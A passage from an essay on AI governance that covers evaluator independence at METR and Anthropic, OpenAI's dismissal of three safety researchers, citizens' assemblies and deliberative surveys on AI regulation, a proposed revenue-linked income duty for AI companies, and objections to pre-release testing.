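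METR's independence still has limits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own the company's shares or depend on it financially. But METR was working inside Anthropic because the company had invited it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic also kept the power to require redactions under the wider access it announced in October. METR has worked with five large AI companies and relies on them for access to their models. An evaluator that needs to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, although METR has not been especially gentle so far.

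Elected politicians have found it harder to see the evidence. In November Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full assessment. The company refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted on its behalf that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy within a week. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the material from competitors, but that reason is much weaker for a committee that promises not to publish it. The company could still worry about leaks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress use its power to demand the documents.

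Britain's government tests models itself, through its AI Security Institute. In a written answer on 3 December, published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a minister said the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models" before their release. But three months earlier, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. A company can skip a voluntary test even when the result would matter most. In *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee raised the question of whether such tests should be compulsory.

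### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who will tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe what the researchers had done.

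Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, which the company itself had brought in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers said in a joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

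Outsiders can't tell who is right, and both accounts may be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to do safety work properly, and OpenAI needs such rules because leaked details could help hackers as well as rivals. But the company made the accusation, judged it and holds most of the evidence. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now say less to evaluators because they don't know what OpenAI will punish. The three researchers fear this is already happening.

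The law offers limited help. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to managers who can act on it. It does not list non-profit evaluators such as METR among these recipients. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list and let an independent body hear disputes about what an employee disclosed.

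Publicity has sometimes changed a company's behaviour without a new law. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and the company dropped the demand. Piper had documents to prove her story, but an employee who takes documents risks the same accusation that OpenAI made in 2026.

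### What people want after hearing both sides

Experts can estimate how fast AI is improving, but they have no special authority to decide whether a faster cure for cancer is worth a greater risk of unemployment. A democracy can put such questions to the public through a citizens' assembly, in which people chosen largely at random hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the subject over several days and vote.

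Citizens' assemblies can show what informed people want, but governments don't have to follow their advice. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country legalise abortion, and 64 per cent of its members favoured allowing it without restriction as to reasons. In a referendum the next year, 66 per cent of voters chose to lift the constitutional ban. Denmark has used a similar method for technology since 1987, when a panel of citizens opposed genetic engineering in animals and parliament then declined to fund it in a research programme. In France, President Macron promised to pass on most of the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but the government later weakened or dropped many of them.

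Surveys can reach more people but give each person less time. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 1,202 American adults that University of Maryland researchers ran that summer. Before giving their opinions, respondents read a briefing and the strongest arguments for and against each proposal, which experts from both sides had checked.

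Respondents heard arguments for and against regulating AI that makes important decisions about people. Between 59 and 69 per cent found the arguments against convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation, while between 77 and 84 per cent found the arguments in favour convincing. In the end, 79 per cent wanted such systems to pass a government test before anyone uses them, almost the same share as in 2024. Charles Knight had blamed opposition to machines on "a want of knowledge", but many of these respondents knew the industry's case, thought it had merit and still wanted the rules.

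They also heard that a treaty banning autonomous weapons might give an advantage to enemies that ignored it. Three-quarters supported the treaty anyway, down from 81 per cent in 2024.

The survey has weaknesses. It drew its respondents from online panels that anyone can join, and few of those invited took part. Most questions were about uses of AI such as hiring and banking, so the answers don't show what people would think of a speed limit on frontier models. In both surveys and assemblies, whoever chooses the arguments has some influence over the result.

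### Turning a promise into a debt

The most direct way to check a promise is to make somebody owe something if it fails. In 2017 Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics company, promised Wisconsin a $10 billion factory and 13,000 jobs. The state offered nearly $3 billion in tax credits, but the contract tied them to actual hiring and investment. Foxconn hired far fewer people than it had agreed to, and in 2020 the state refused to pay. The next year the two sides reduced the plan to 1,454 jobs and the credits to $80 million. The contract covered both success and failure, so officials didn't have to predict which would happen. It didn't fully protect the public, though, because local authorities had already spent heavily on land and roads.

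Most of the AI companies' income proposals contain no such terms. Suppose a company says, "We will make sure that everyone shares in the prosperity AI creates." Nobody could take it to court over that sentence. Congress could turn it into a duty like this one:

| Term | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Payer | Every company with more than $20 billion a year in American revenue from AI |
| Amount | 10 per cent of that revenue above $20 billion, divided equally among all adults |
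| Trigger | Fewer than 78 per cent of Americans aged 25 to 54 have a job for six months in a row, by official statistics |
| Date | First payment within 90 days of the trigger, then once a year until employment recovers |
| Penalty | An extra 1 per cent of the unpaid amount for each week of delay |

If all of OpenAI's revenue of about $50 billion a year came from the United States, the company would owe $3 billion, or about $11 per adult. That is tiny compared with a basic income, but the payment would grow with the industry. A single company with $500 billion of revenue would owe $48 billion, or about $180 per adult.

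The penalty has to be larger than what the company gains by paying late. If OpenAI could earn 10 per cent a year on its money, paying $3 billion ten weeks late would gain it about $58 million, but it would owe a penalty of $300 million.

Each term would cause arguments. Google could claim that little of its advertising revenue comes from AI. The trigger also ignores why people are out of work, which companies would call unfair. About 80 per cent of Americans in this age group had a job in 2025, but the share stayed below 78 per cent for about seven years after the 2008 financial crisis, which AI did not cause. The alternative is to prove how many jobs AI has eliminated, but economists have been unable to do that, and the companies could dispute any estimate in court for years.

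A future Congress could also repeal the duty, but only by a public vote, whereas OpenAI removed the cap on its investors' returns without one. Governments can also write conditions into contracts, as Wisconsin did, when a company wants something from them, such as land, electricity or a tax break.

### Slow, captured or costly

Critics of the OTA had a point about speed, since a two-year study of an AI model would describe a product that its maker had already replaced. But checking can be faster. METR took eleven weeks, and Britain's parliamentary office writes short briefings. Some questions also stay relevant longer. Whether displaced workers should receive an income doesn't depend on which model displaced them, and legislators can agree years in advance on what would trigger that income.

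Capture is harder to prevent, because anyone who knows enough to judge an AI company is someone the company might want to hire. A levy on the whole industry could pay for evaluators, so that none depended on a single firm, and the law could make them wait before taking a job with a company they had assessed. Having several evaluators who start from different assumptions also helps. METR measured progress mainly on well-specified tasks. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes ongoing tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. Stronger models have come out since, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests. Both findings can be true, and a senator who had heard only one would have a poor idea of how close AI is to improving itself without people.

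The most serious objection is that delay can do harm. If a new model would help doctors save lives, some patients could die because its release was held up for a month of testing. Much of the scrutiny described here avoids this problem because a company can keep working while METR studies it or an assembly meets, but compulsory tests before release do not. One compromise would be to give testers a deadline and let the company release the model if they miss it, unless early results point to a danger of mass harm.

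Kapoor and colleagues also worry about rules that protect existing arrangements for their own sake. They mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. But they don't conclude that governments should step aside. They think AI will transform society, at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on the technology. If clinical trials will slow down AI's cures, they want to ask how to make the trials faster without making them less reliable. They think many AI chief executives ignore such obstacles, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down.

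They call for reform of the institutions that organise knowledge, work and government, and for much more attention to resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers is safer whether the next attack comes from AI agents or a teenager. Officials could therefore prepare without first deciding whose forecast to believe. Some of the money may come from the industry. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns part of OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". Governments that rely on that money would have one more reason not to upset OpenAI.

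Resilience can't help the people a catastrophe kills, so there is still a case for testing the most dangerous models. Kapoor and colleagues' argument also depends on a forecast, that organisations will change slowly enough for reformers to keep up. If METR's estimate is right, reformers have about half as much time to respond to each step in AI's progress as they had two years ago.
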